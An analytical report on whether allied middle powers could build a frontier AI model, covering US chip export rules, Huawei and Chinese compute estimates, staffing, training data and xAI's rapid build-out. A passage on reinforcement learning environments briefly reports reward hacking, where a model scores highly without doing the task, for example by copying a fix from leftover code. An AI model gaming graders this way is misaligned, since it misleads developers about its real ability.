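For the allies in Leicht's coalition, the most important part of the rule may be a provision that lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list without a new law, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The provision is aimed at countries from which chips leak to China, and nothing suggests that the government plans to use it against Europe. But it could be used to end an ally's unrestricted access quickly.

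Leicht points out that Washington might sell chips to China while refusing them to its allies. Cutting China off gives it more reason to develop its own chips, which hurts the United States in the long term. Refusing allies that have no chip industry of their own doesn't carry this risk. However, Nvidia wants more customers, which works in these allies' favor, and it has had considerable influence on the government.

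Unlike the order that disabled Fable 5, a cut-off would leave chips already in a data centre running. The coalition would keep the compute it had but couldn't add more, and after about four years it would need replacement chips. A cut-off would do more damage if it came earlier in the project.

### Threatening to withhold machines and memory

Leicht's answer to this risk is what he calls a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped the chip sales, the coalition would stop supplying EUV machines, raw materials and, if Japan and South Korea had joined, memory. Leicht thinks this is more promising than the usual talk of using ASML as leverage, because the whole coalition would back the threat and it would put pressure on Nvidia as well as the government. Nvidia's business depends on these supplies, so it could lobby for the sales to continue. The coalition would also ask very little of Washington,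 which would only have to let an American company keep selling its products.

The two main threats are that ASML could stop selling EUV machines or stop servicing them. If it stopped selling them, TSMC could keep using the machines it has, so the effect on chip output would build up over years as new factories stood empty. Stopping service would do damage much sooner, but to TSMC, and Taiwan isn't part of the dispute. ASML also depends on American parts, including its EUV light source, which it makes in California, and Washington could cut off those parts in return.

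Withholding memory would work faster. SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the world's HBM, and Nvidia can't finish a chip without it. But the threat depends on South Korea, which Leicht doesn't expect to join reliably because it needs American security guarantees. The coalition's core members could make only the slower threat. Either embargo would also reduce the supply of chips the coalition wanted to buy.

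Leicht calls the shield "a highly risky bet" because it uses up leverage that the same governments could use to secure access to American models. It would probably work best early, while American officials still doubt that the project will succeed and see little reason to risk their own supply. Washington would have more reason to stop the coalition once it came close to the frontier, but by then most of the chips might have arrived.

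### What Huawei can make

China, unlike America's allies, has spent years trying to replace the whole supply chain. Epoch AI's study covers Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and multiplies the number of its Ascend chips by each chip's performance. The best Ascend of 2026, the 950, performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4-bit precision, compared with 13.5 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's B300. At 8-bit precision, the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

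Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. It arrived at this number by adding up the memory available from each source:

| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably similar to the kind used in phones and laptops, from the Chinese company CXMT |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM from a 2024 stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 |
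| 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller firm XMC |
| 80,000 | HBM from smuggling in 2026 |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to a quarter of Nvidia's total, but they provide only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is no more than 6%. These figures are based on chip specifications, and the real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run.

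The gap is smaller for some uses, such as writing out an answer, where speed depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory. If the better version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much memory speed per dollar as a B300. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system joins 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. The system's performance will depend on how well software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

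Much of Huawei's earlier output was designed in China but made abroad. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in violation of US export controls. Chinese buyers also acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before controls on memory took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the controls. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

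### From too little memory to slower chips

Without foreign or slower memory, Huawei would be far weaker. Epoch AI estimates that chips with Chinese HBM alone would provide about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The reason for the gap changes along the way, as Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's advantage shows:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
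|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | almost 200 times | about 100 times |

Memory becomes less scarce because CXMT is expanding quickly. The company used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Nvidia moves to chips that deliver much more performance per gigabyte of memory, but Huawei can't follow because SMIC has no EUV machines. SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by late 2028, mostly by using larger dies and putting more of them in each package, which makes manufacturing failures more common and more expensive.

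The figures for 2028 are less certain than those for 2026 because they depend on the specifications of the Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia hasn't settled. If Nvidia fits it with more memory than Epoch AI assumes, the second row of the table will show a smaller advantage. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, so China is narrowing the gap in serving models, though it remains far behind in training compute.

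Smuggling would help, but not enough to close the gap. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. That would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI finds implausible. Huawei's output would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million, but Nvidia would still produce nine times as much.

In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but Nvidia supplies most of the world, while a state needs enough chips for just one frontier developer. Huawei would take eight and a half years to make the equivalent of Leicht's fleet at its 2026 rate, and five to eight months at the optimistic 2030 rate, although by then the frontier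 would require far more.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it aims to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process with the older machines it has. Phone chips will use stacked logic first, and the first Ascend chip with it should arrive in 2030. Stacking two dies makes the yield problem much worse because both must work. If 70% of small dies work, about half of the pairs will work, but if only 12% of large dies work, about 1% of the pairs will.

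China can still buy many of the tools for stacking chips, including bonding machines from the Dutch company Besi, whose share of revenue from China rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked chips with much denser layers in 2028, and expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Unlike Huawei, an allied middle power could legally buy the EUV machines and memory that China lacks. But it would start without anything like Huawei's design teams or SMIC's experience, and Huawei has needed years of state support to get this far. Making chips at home is therefore a plan for the 2030s and wouldn't help a state reach the frontier within five years.

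### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Published estimates of how many chips Huawei will make in 2026 differ up to eightfold:

| Source | Huawei's chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | not given |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | under 4% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 4–5% |

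The lowest and third figures are more consistent than they appear. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast how many chips CXMT's memory could support, and their figure is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. They expected the stockpile of foreign memory to be gone by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI found some left over. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in half its chips. SemiAnalysis also calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips in 2026 without any limit on HBM, so the memory shortage alone prevented most of its potential output.

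*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), bases its Huawei forecasts on public production estimates rather than on memory supply. The median case takes the high end of those estimates for 2025, 400,000 chips, and assumes growth to 1 million in 2026. The aggressive case doubles both numbers. McGuire also assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026, almost a million more than Epoch AI now expects, which makes Huawei's share look smaller.

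One of McGuire's reasons for a low starting point seems to be mistaken. He cites SemiAnalysis as forecasting 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025, but its September report gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000–300,000 for 2026. His aggressive case therefore matches the better evidence for 2025, although he presents it as far above what most analysts believed.

Huawei's revenue forecast offers a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips this year. That would be an average of $8,000 per chip, well below the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for the better version of the Ascend 950. Huawei may be charging much less for its other chips, or it may sell fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

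Neither possibility would change the comparison with Nvidia much. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. The studies disagree widely about the number of chips, but each chip adds so little compute that they all put Huawei's share at 5% or less. The studies are not fully independent, because several of them build on SemiAnalysis data.

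### Progress in Chinese memory and lithography

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about Chinese memory. The consultancy puts China one generation behind in HBM, with CXMT shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, two years after SK Hynix did so in volume, and planning HBM4 for 2027. Epoch AI puts the lag at two generations. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because first shipments come well before volume production, and CXMT's problem in 2026 is making too little HBM of any generation.

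Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow by a third in 2026, but the newsletter AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity. SMIC is also running a pilot line for 5-nanometre chips on DUV machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030.

More wafers won't help Huawei much while it is short of memory, since a small share of SMIC's capacity is already enough for more than a million Ascend dies. The extra capacity will matter later in the decade, when Huawei needs more silicon in each package to make up for its weaker process.

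### Where China's compute came from in 2026

China has also imported chips, legally and illegally. One forecast from early 2026 was that it would acquire compute equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, or 320,000 B300s, that year, with a 90% range of 375,000 to 1.5 million H100s. Legal imports of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, would provide about 60%. Huawei would make 25%, and the rest would come from smuggling and from Ascend chips that foreign factories made illegally.

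The forecast seemed reasonable in January, when Washington began to consider individual licences for H200 exports. But by April Nvidia had recorded no revenue from H200 sales in China, according to AI Central. The US required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad, so shipments got stuck at customs. In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Washington had apparently licensed up to 100,000 chips for each approved company, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

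AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and planned no further shipments. She gave no reason for stopping. AsiaOne also cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't admit them in large numbers.

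These figures are inconsistent. If an H200 sells for about $30,000, $2.4 billion pays for 80,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Either the count in Hong Kong is much too high, or Nvidia hadn't recorded most of the sales as revenue.

Legal imports would exceed the forecast's figure of about 480,000 if Beijing admitted all 600,000 before the end of the year, and would fall far short of it if Beijing admitted none. Assuming 80,000 imported H200s, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and the forecast's figure for smuggling, Huawei would supply about four fifths of China's new compute, compared with a quarter in the forecast. The lower estimate that Feith cites is close to the forecast's figure for Huawei. If that estimate is right, China acquired much less compute than forecast.

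Beijing continued to restrict imports after Washington approved the H200, which also contradicts two predictions. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of weaker Nvidia chips was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones, and SemiAnalysis expected Beijing to give in once Huawei ran out of HBM. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a widespread view in China that relying on the H200 would make the country's AI development depend on a supply that Washington can cut off at will. China's shortage of compute in 2026 is therefore partly its own choice, so the size of the shortage overstates the effect of American export controls.

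Smuggling is harder to measure. In another study, Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the compute China had legally imported or made itself. Most of the allegations haven't been proved in court, and other cases must have gone undiscovered. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

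Renting chips may have mattered more than either. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under a 2009 official opinion, remote use of a computer didn't count as an export, so Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's AI compute by more than 60%.

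The November rule restricts this by requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. Leicht's project would depend on rented chips in its first years, and the US government has now shown that it can restrict rentals as well as sales.

Estimates of China's total compute remain very rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from chip supply, and a separate ChinaTalk analysis by Nick Corvino got the same number from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino's number depends on the assumption that companies use only 20% of their total capacity at any time. Corvino starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents in use,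 so assuming 40% would give a total of 1.4 million. Even 2.8 million is less than two fifths of the fleet in Leicht's plan.

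## Evidence on staff, know-how and data

Even a state with 3 million chips would need people who know how to train a frontier model on them, and data to train it with. The evidence on both is weaker than on chips. Developers publish little about either, so much of the evidence comes from recruiters, vendors and employees who speak anonymously.

### What the staff know that papers leave out

Chinese researchers talk about a model's "recipe". *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr on Wallstreetcn, lists the model's size, data mixture and training route, along with various tricks, as parts of the recipe. Researchers learn most of this through failed experiments. 36Kr compares it to early chip-making, where companies couldn't fully describe their manufacturing process in a patent.

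Training a frontier model requires knowing how to keep a very large run working properly. Thousands of chips work on one calculation for months, and some faults corrupt the results without stopping the run. When OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a rare bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a standard software library, caused such errors. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, OpenAI's engineers needed extensive debugging to find it. ZenML, another software company, reports that the engineers monitored many statistics and adjusted the system throughout the run. Reading about this bug won't help a newcomer much in finding others.

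Ning Mingliang (2026) estimates in *AI人才天价薪酬背后* that a failed run on tens of thousands of chips can waste between several million and more than ten million dollars within days. But the experience gained from training large models lasts, and Weights & Biases reports that after GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people. This is encouraging for a state that wants to match an existing model, provided it can hire some people with that experience.

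Researchers also have to choose which experiments to repeat at a larger scale. OpenAI did several large test runs before GPT-4.5's final run, but few ideas can be tested this way. Someone who has seen many promising ideas fail at scale can keep a new laboratory from repeating those failures, which rarely appear in papers.

Building environments for reinforcement learning takes a different kind of experience. An environment is a simulated workplace in which a model can act, such as a copy of a shopping site or a software project. Each task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. The respondents' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may find the answer in a later version of the code that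 the builder forgot to remove. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking.

The difficulty of a task also matters, because the training method compares several attempts at it, and the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. A developer therefore has to keep finding harder tasks as its model improves.

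Few people seem to have led this kind of work. A headhunter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, and a ByteDance recruiter described a 2024 target list of a few hundred. Recruiters profit from scarcity, so these numbers may be low. But ByteDance acted as if such experience was hard to replace. It spent eight months recruiting Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind, to lead its model team. He replaced a senior engineer who had never trained a large language model. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds a similarly small network behind the leading commercial models and traces most of these models to people who had worked at OpenAI and, before that, Google Brain.

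### How large the teams are and what they earn

The people who can lead a project need many others to carry it out. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British company Zeki Data counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies in August 2026. That is an average of about 2,100 per company, excluding managers and sales staff, and it may be too low because Zeki used only public information. Research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022.

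The available pay figures overlap more than one might expect:

| Role | Pay per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic | about $350,000 | Epoch AI |
| Junior researcher at DeepSeek | $100,000–200,000 | Epoch AI |
| Ordinary model researcher at a Chinese developer | $280,000–420,000 | Wallstreetcn |
| Most sought-after new graduates in China | $700,000 or more | Wallstreetcn |
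| Star researchers, 10–20 per large Chinese company | $1.4 million or more | Wallstreetcn |
| The top few people in each Chinese model team | $14 million or more | Wallstreetcn |

Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. The 36Kr figures suggest that other Chinese companies now pay experienced researchers about as much as American companies pay junior ones. These figures come from headhunters and unnamed employees, and the top of the range is especially doubtful. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts elite packages at up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million).

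At the very top, American offers are far higher. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta offered up to $300 million over four years during its 2025 hiring campaign. A European or Canadian project would compete with such offers for some of the people it wanted most.

### Where researchers train and work

The best data on migration come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. It found that 57% had taken their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. Of the same group, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, which leaves about a quarter for all other countries. In 2022, the shares by workplace were 46% for the United States and 27% for China.

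China is keeping more of the people it trains. The share of researchers with a Chinese first degree who work in China rose from 57% to 69% in three years. The equivalent share is 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe. But the United States still gains far more researchers than it loses. About 30 people with Chinese degrees work there for each person with an American degree who works in China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, also conclude that American strength in AI depends on Chinese talent.

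These figures are mildly encouraging for a middle power. A quarter of the conference's 25,677 authors is about 6,400 people, and many of the Europeans who left might consider returning. But writing a good conference paper is different from running a frontier training run. The figures may also understate how many of the best people work at American companies, because companies that publish less have fewer authors to count. Google was the leading institution in 2022, and Peking University had replaced it by 2025.

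### Leicht's $65 billion for staff

Leicht wants most of his project's staff to come from frontier developers. The seven founders would receive about $2.5 billion between them, or some $360 million each, because people of that standing already own valuable shares in their companies. Compensating the other recruits for the shares they gave up would cost at least $10 billion.

The 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion over four years, an average of $3.3 million a year each. That is more than nine times what OpenAI or Anthropic pays a junior researcher. Leicht sets the figure high because his project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares, but it still looks generous. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* found that when senior engineers resigned, Meta was offering them an extra $400,000 to just over $1 million over three years to stay. If the technical staff cost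 half what Leicht assumes, the project would save $20 billion.

His allowance for the 150 senior researchers may be too low. If each were paid as much as Meta's largest offers, they alone would cost $45 billion. Even in that extreme case, the total would be only about $78 billion with the saving on technical staff included. Difficulty finding the people is more likely to make the plan fail than the expense of paying them.

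A staff of 3,150 equals 15% of everyone Zeki counted at the ten companies. If just over half came from frontier developers, the project would need to recruit about 1,600 people from them. Ning reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The figures aren't directly comparable because Leicht would also hire engineers, but the project would have to recruit on a larger scale than Meta, without Meta's existing teams, and lose far fewer people.

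Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that, besides money, leading researchers want computing power, influence over what their company builds and freedom to follow their own technical ideas. Leicht would try to attract them through respected founders, ideally citizens of the member countries. He would also buy about half of the AI sector in those countries, including teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. But he wouldn't build the project around them, because he thinks top researchers see them as failed contenders.

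Some recent evidence suggests that strong researchers will work outside the United States. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Keeping a founding team together is harder. Thinking Machines, a well-funded American start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios.

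Researchers who care about computing power would also have to use rented chips at first, while their former colleagues gained more compute every month. In his earlier essay *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advised these countries not to build frontier models, partly because the talent gap was so large. His later plan offers enough money to change that, but whether enough people would come is untested.

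### Methods that move with people

Leicht describes hiring from rivals as a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage, because recruits bring their old employer's methods with them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites studies of other industries that support the general idea. In these studies, companies gained technical knowledge by hiring engineers from firms that had more of it, and restrictions on changing jobs reduced this effect.

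The evidence from AI is less rigorous. 36Kr credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with rapidly improving ByteDance's image and video models. It also reports that a main contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 joined Moonshot, where he worked on training Kimi K3 to write software, one of Zhipu's strengths. Some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, so a rival can learn something without hiring anyone. These accounts are plausible, but they come mostly from insiders and recruiters, and nobody can observe how the models would have turned out without the new recruits.

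A recruit can bring ideas and judgement, but not the code, the datasets or the records of thousands of experiments. Epoch AI also points out that staff move in both directions, so leaders learn from followers too. One study it cites found that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2–3%. Market value is a poor measure of know-how, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that hiring could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

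Epoch AI thinks companies around San Francisco probably have an advantage because knowledge passes between nearby companies. Leicht would spread his project over several cities to satisfy its member governments and suit recruits, which would make informal exchange harder even within the project.

He expects hiring to become less useful because developers are dividing their work into more isolated groups and AI agents reduce the need for colleagues to share information. Other sources show companies guarding their methods more closely. Nolan notes that Google DeepMind introduced stricter reviews of its papers and a six-month delay for some sensitive ones. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that after Meta took over most of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, several rivals largely stopped buying from it so that Meta wouldn't see their requests.

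But staff were still moving freely between AI companies in 2026. In June, a co-leader of Google's Gemini project left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic within a day of each other. In 2023, Google DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, and it now hires about two. Fortune (2025) reported a 67% retention rate at OpenAI for people hired in the previous two years.

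Anthropic gained 22 people for every one who left in 2025, according to Zeki. Ning puts the median tenure of its researchers at only 0.8 years, but growth can explain this without rapid turnover. A company that grows 152% a year doubles its staff in nine months, so half of its researchers would be that new even if nobody left. Anthropic perhaps has the most useful knowledge of any developer, but it supplies few recruits, although even a small number could be valuable.

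The evidence shows that published research is becoming a weaker source of know-how, but it does not yet show the same for hiring. Outsiders can't tell whether a typical recruit now knows less than one did in 2023. Hiring also carries legal risk. Apple is suing OpenAI over claims that it drew confidential information out of job candidates. A state-backed project would face a further risk that private rivals don't, because American law punishes the theft of trade secrets more severely when it benefits a foreign government.

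### Coding agents as substitute staff

AI agents could make up for part of a staff shortage. Leicht expects them to outnumber humans at frontier developers in 2027. He allots $3 billion to foreign agents, which is $2 billion a year, or over $600,000 a year for each of the project's employees. That would buy a lot of help, but only if a supplier were willing to sell it to the project.

Sellers have reasons to refuse. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this would be selling a competitor its most important tool. Leicht suggests that OpenAI might be more willing, or that the project could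 offer to run American agents on its own chips. The US government could block either arrangement.

The project could use open-weight models instead. They would be weaker than the agents its competitors use, so the project would save some labour, but its research would be slower than theirs.

Agents are also likely to replace some staff more easily than others. They do best on work whose results can be tested, such as much of the programming that Leicht's 3,000 technical staff would do. Decisions about which uncertain idea deserves a large experiment are harder to check, and a wrong one can cost millions of dollars. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came from agents working alongside very experienced researchers, so it is weak evidence for what agents could do in a new laboratory without such people.

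Axios reports that some researchers expect their expertise to lose value as AI takes over more of this work. If they are right, a state that started later would need fewer researchers but would depend even more on access to AI agents.

### Five kinds of training data

Leicht's budget has no separate item for data. This omission matters less for the total than it might seem, because the kinds of data that a state can buy are cheap compared with chips:

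| Kind of data | Prices | How a state could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Free to read, but costly to filter and legally risky | Collect it, or change the law to allow more use |
| Licensed material | Varies by contract, with no reliable market price for 2026 | Buy it, or open records the state holds |
| Expert-written tasks | $200–2,000 each, rarely $20,000 | Buy them or employ experts |
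| Reinforcement learning environments | About $20,000 for a simple website, up to $300,000 for a complex product | Buy or build them |
| User interactions | No normal market price | Earn them by having users, or buy a company that has them |

**Public text** alone gives no developer much advantage, since all of them could train on the same internet, as Kourabi and Patel note. The skill lies in choosing and cleaning it. Taking text without permission can be expensive later. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic paid $450 million in August 2026 as part of its settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A government can reduce this risk for a national project by changing copyright law, which a private company can't do.

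**Licensed material** includes newspapers, scientific journals and company archives. A state could buy licences as developers do, and it has more power than they do over records in public hospitals, courts and agencies, subject to privacy law. In the earlier essay, Leicht names industrial and strategic data as something middle powers could offer, and cites Israel and Singapore as strong in this area. Such data could make a model unusually good at running a factory or reading medical scans, but there is little reason to think it would make up for a general lack of compute.

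**Expert-written tasks** have become more important as developers have moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, 100,000 tasks would cost $20–200 million. Training on them would add about $240 million in compute costs, based on an estimate Barber and Denain cite of $2,400 per task. The compute wasted on a bad task can therefore cost more than the task itself.

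Developers can also produce some tasks automatically. One project that Kourabi and Patel describe took 450,000 proposed changes from public software projects and kept only those with a clear problem and a test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5% of the original set. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train V3.2. The method works less well for law or medicine, where no ready-made test can check the answer. But Europe has many lawyers and doctors who can write tasks in their own languages for a model to translate.

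**Reinforcement learning environments** are also for sale, though information about their prices comes mainly from a few interviews. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, these would cost less than $20 million. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to press reports cited by Barber and Denain. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected developers' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $1 billion a year for four years would add less than 1% to Leicht's budget.

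Suppliers in this market don't seem to sell only to American customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that purchased environments did much to improve those two companies' models. But many smaller vendors work for only one to three customers under exclusive contracts, so a latecomer might not get the best material. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies were too buggy to use, so a project without experienced staff could easily buy the wrong things.

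Demand is growing for environments that imitate office work, and the companies that make office software know that work best. Some of these companies are in member countries, such as SAP in Germany and Shopify in Canada. A coalition could pay both companies to build environments around their own products, or make doing so a condition of public contracts.

**User interactions** are the hardest data to obtain because they come from people using a model for real work. They show which requests matter and where the model fails. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, used such data to train competitive models without the resources of a frontier developer. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents, spreadsheets and maps, and has made it harder for others to copy data from some of its services.

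A government could create a user base by requiring its own offices to use the national model, and Leicht expects governments to be the project's main early customers. He also considers measures to push private companies to use the model. Both would produce useful data, but the first model would probably be worse than the American ones available at the time. Companies forced to use it would lose productivity, and civil servants might use it only for routine tasks, so the developers would learn little about difficult ones.

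## Companies that tried to spend their way to the frontier

Two American companies have already tried something close to what Leicht proposes. xAI started in 2023 with no models or data centres, and within two years it owned one of the largest training clusters in the world. Meta had plenty of money, chips and users, but its models fell far behind in 2025 and it had to rebuild its AI laboratory. Both companies differ from a government in many ways besides their budgets, but they are still the best evidence on how quickly a company with a very large budget can build a good model, and whether it can then keep its place.

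### xAI reaches the frontier

Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July with a founding team of twelve. Its first model, Grok, followed in November. In 2024 the company turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. The first 100,000 Nvidia chips were running after 122 days, and xAI doubled the number in another 92.

*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes Colossus as the largest fully operational single training cluster in September 2025, with roughly 200,000 H100-generation chips and 30,000 Blackwells. That is about 275,000 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth of what OpenAI was using at the end of the year. xAI therefore led in the size of a single site but had much less total compute than OpenAI.

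xAI began a second site in March 2025 by buying a warehouse. By late August it had installed enough cooling for about 110,000 Blackwell chips. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI did in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15. Opposition to gas turbines in Memphis could have delayed the project, so xAI bought a former power station just across the state border in Mississippi. Regulators there let it run turbines for up to twelve months without a permit, and it rented many of the turbines instead of waiting for new ones.

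xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, $10 billion in mid-2025 and $20 billion in January 2026, partly as debt. Customers contributed very little. Ontiveros and colleagues found no meaningful revenue from outside Musk's own companies, and expected the second site to cost tens of billions of dollars. Investors from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, some of them state funds, helped to pay for xAI, so governments were already spending money on a frontier developer without running one.

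Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI announced in February 2025, took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, nearly twelve times as much as Grok-2. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out ten days later, used about the same amount of compute, and scored 1.5 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In less than two years, then, xAI had learned to build a conventional language model about as efficiently as OpenAI.

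But the leaders were already moving to reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 had come out a month before Grok 3 and scored about the same with a hundredth of the training compute, although it uses more compute to answer each question. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about three points higher than Grok 3 with roughly a tenth of its training compute. xAI had caught up in one method just as a better one was replacing it. The same could easily happen to a national project that takes years to build.

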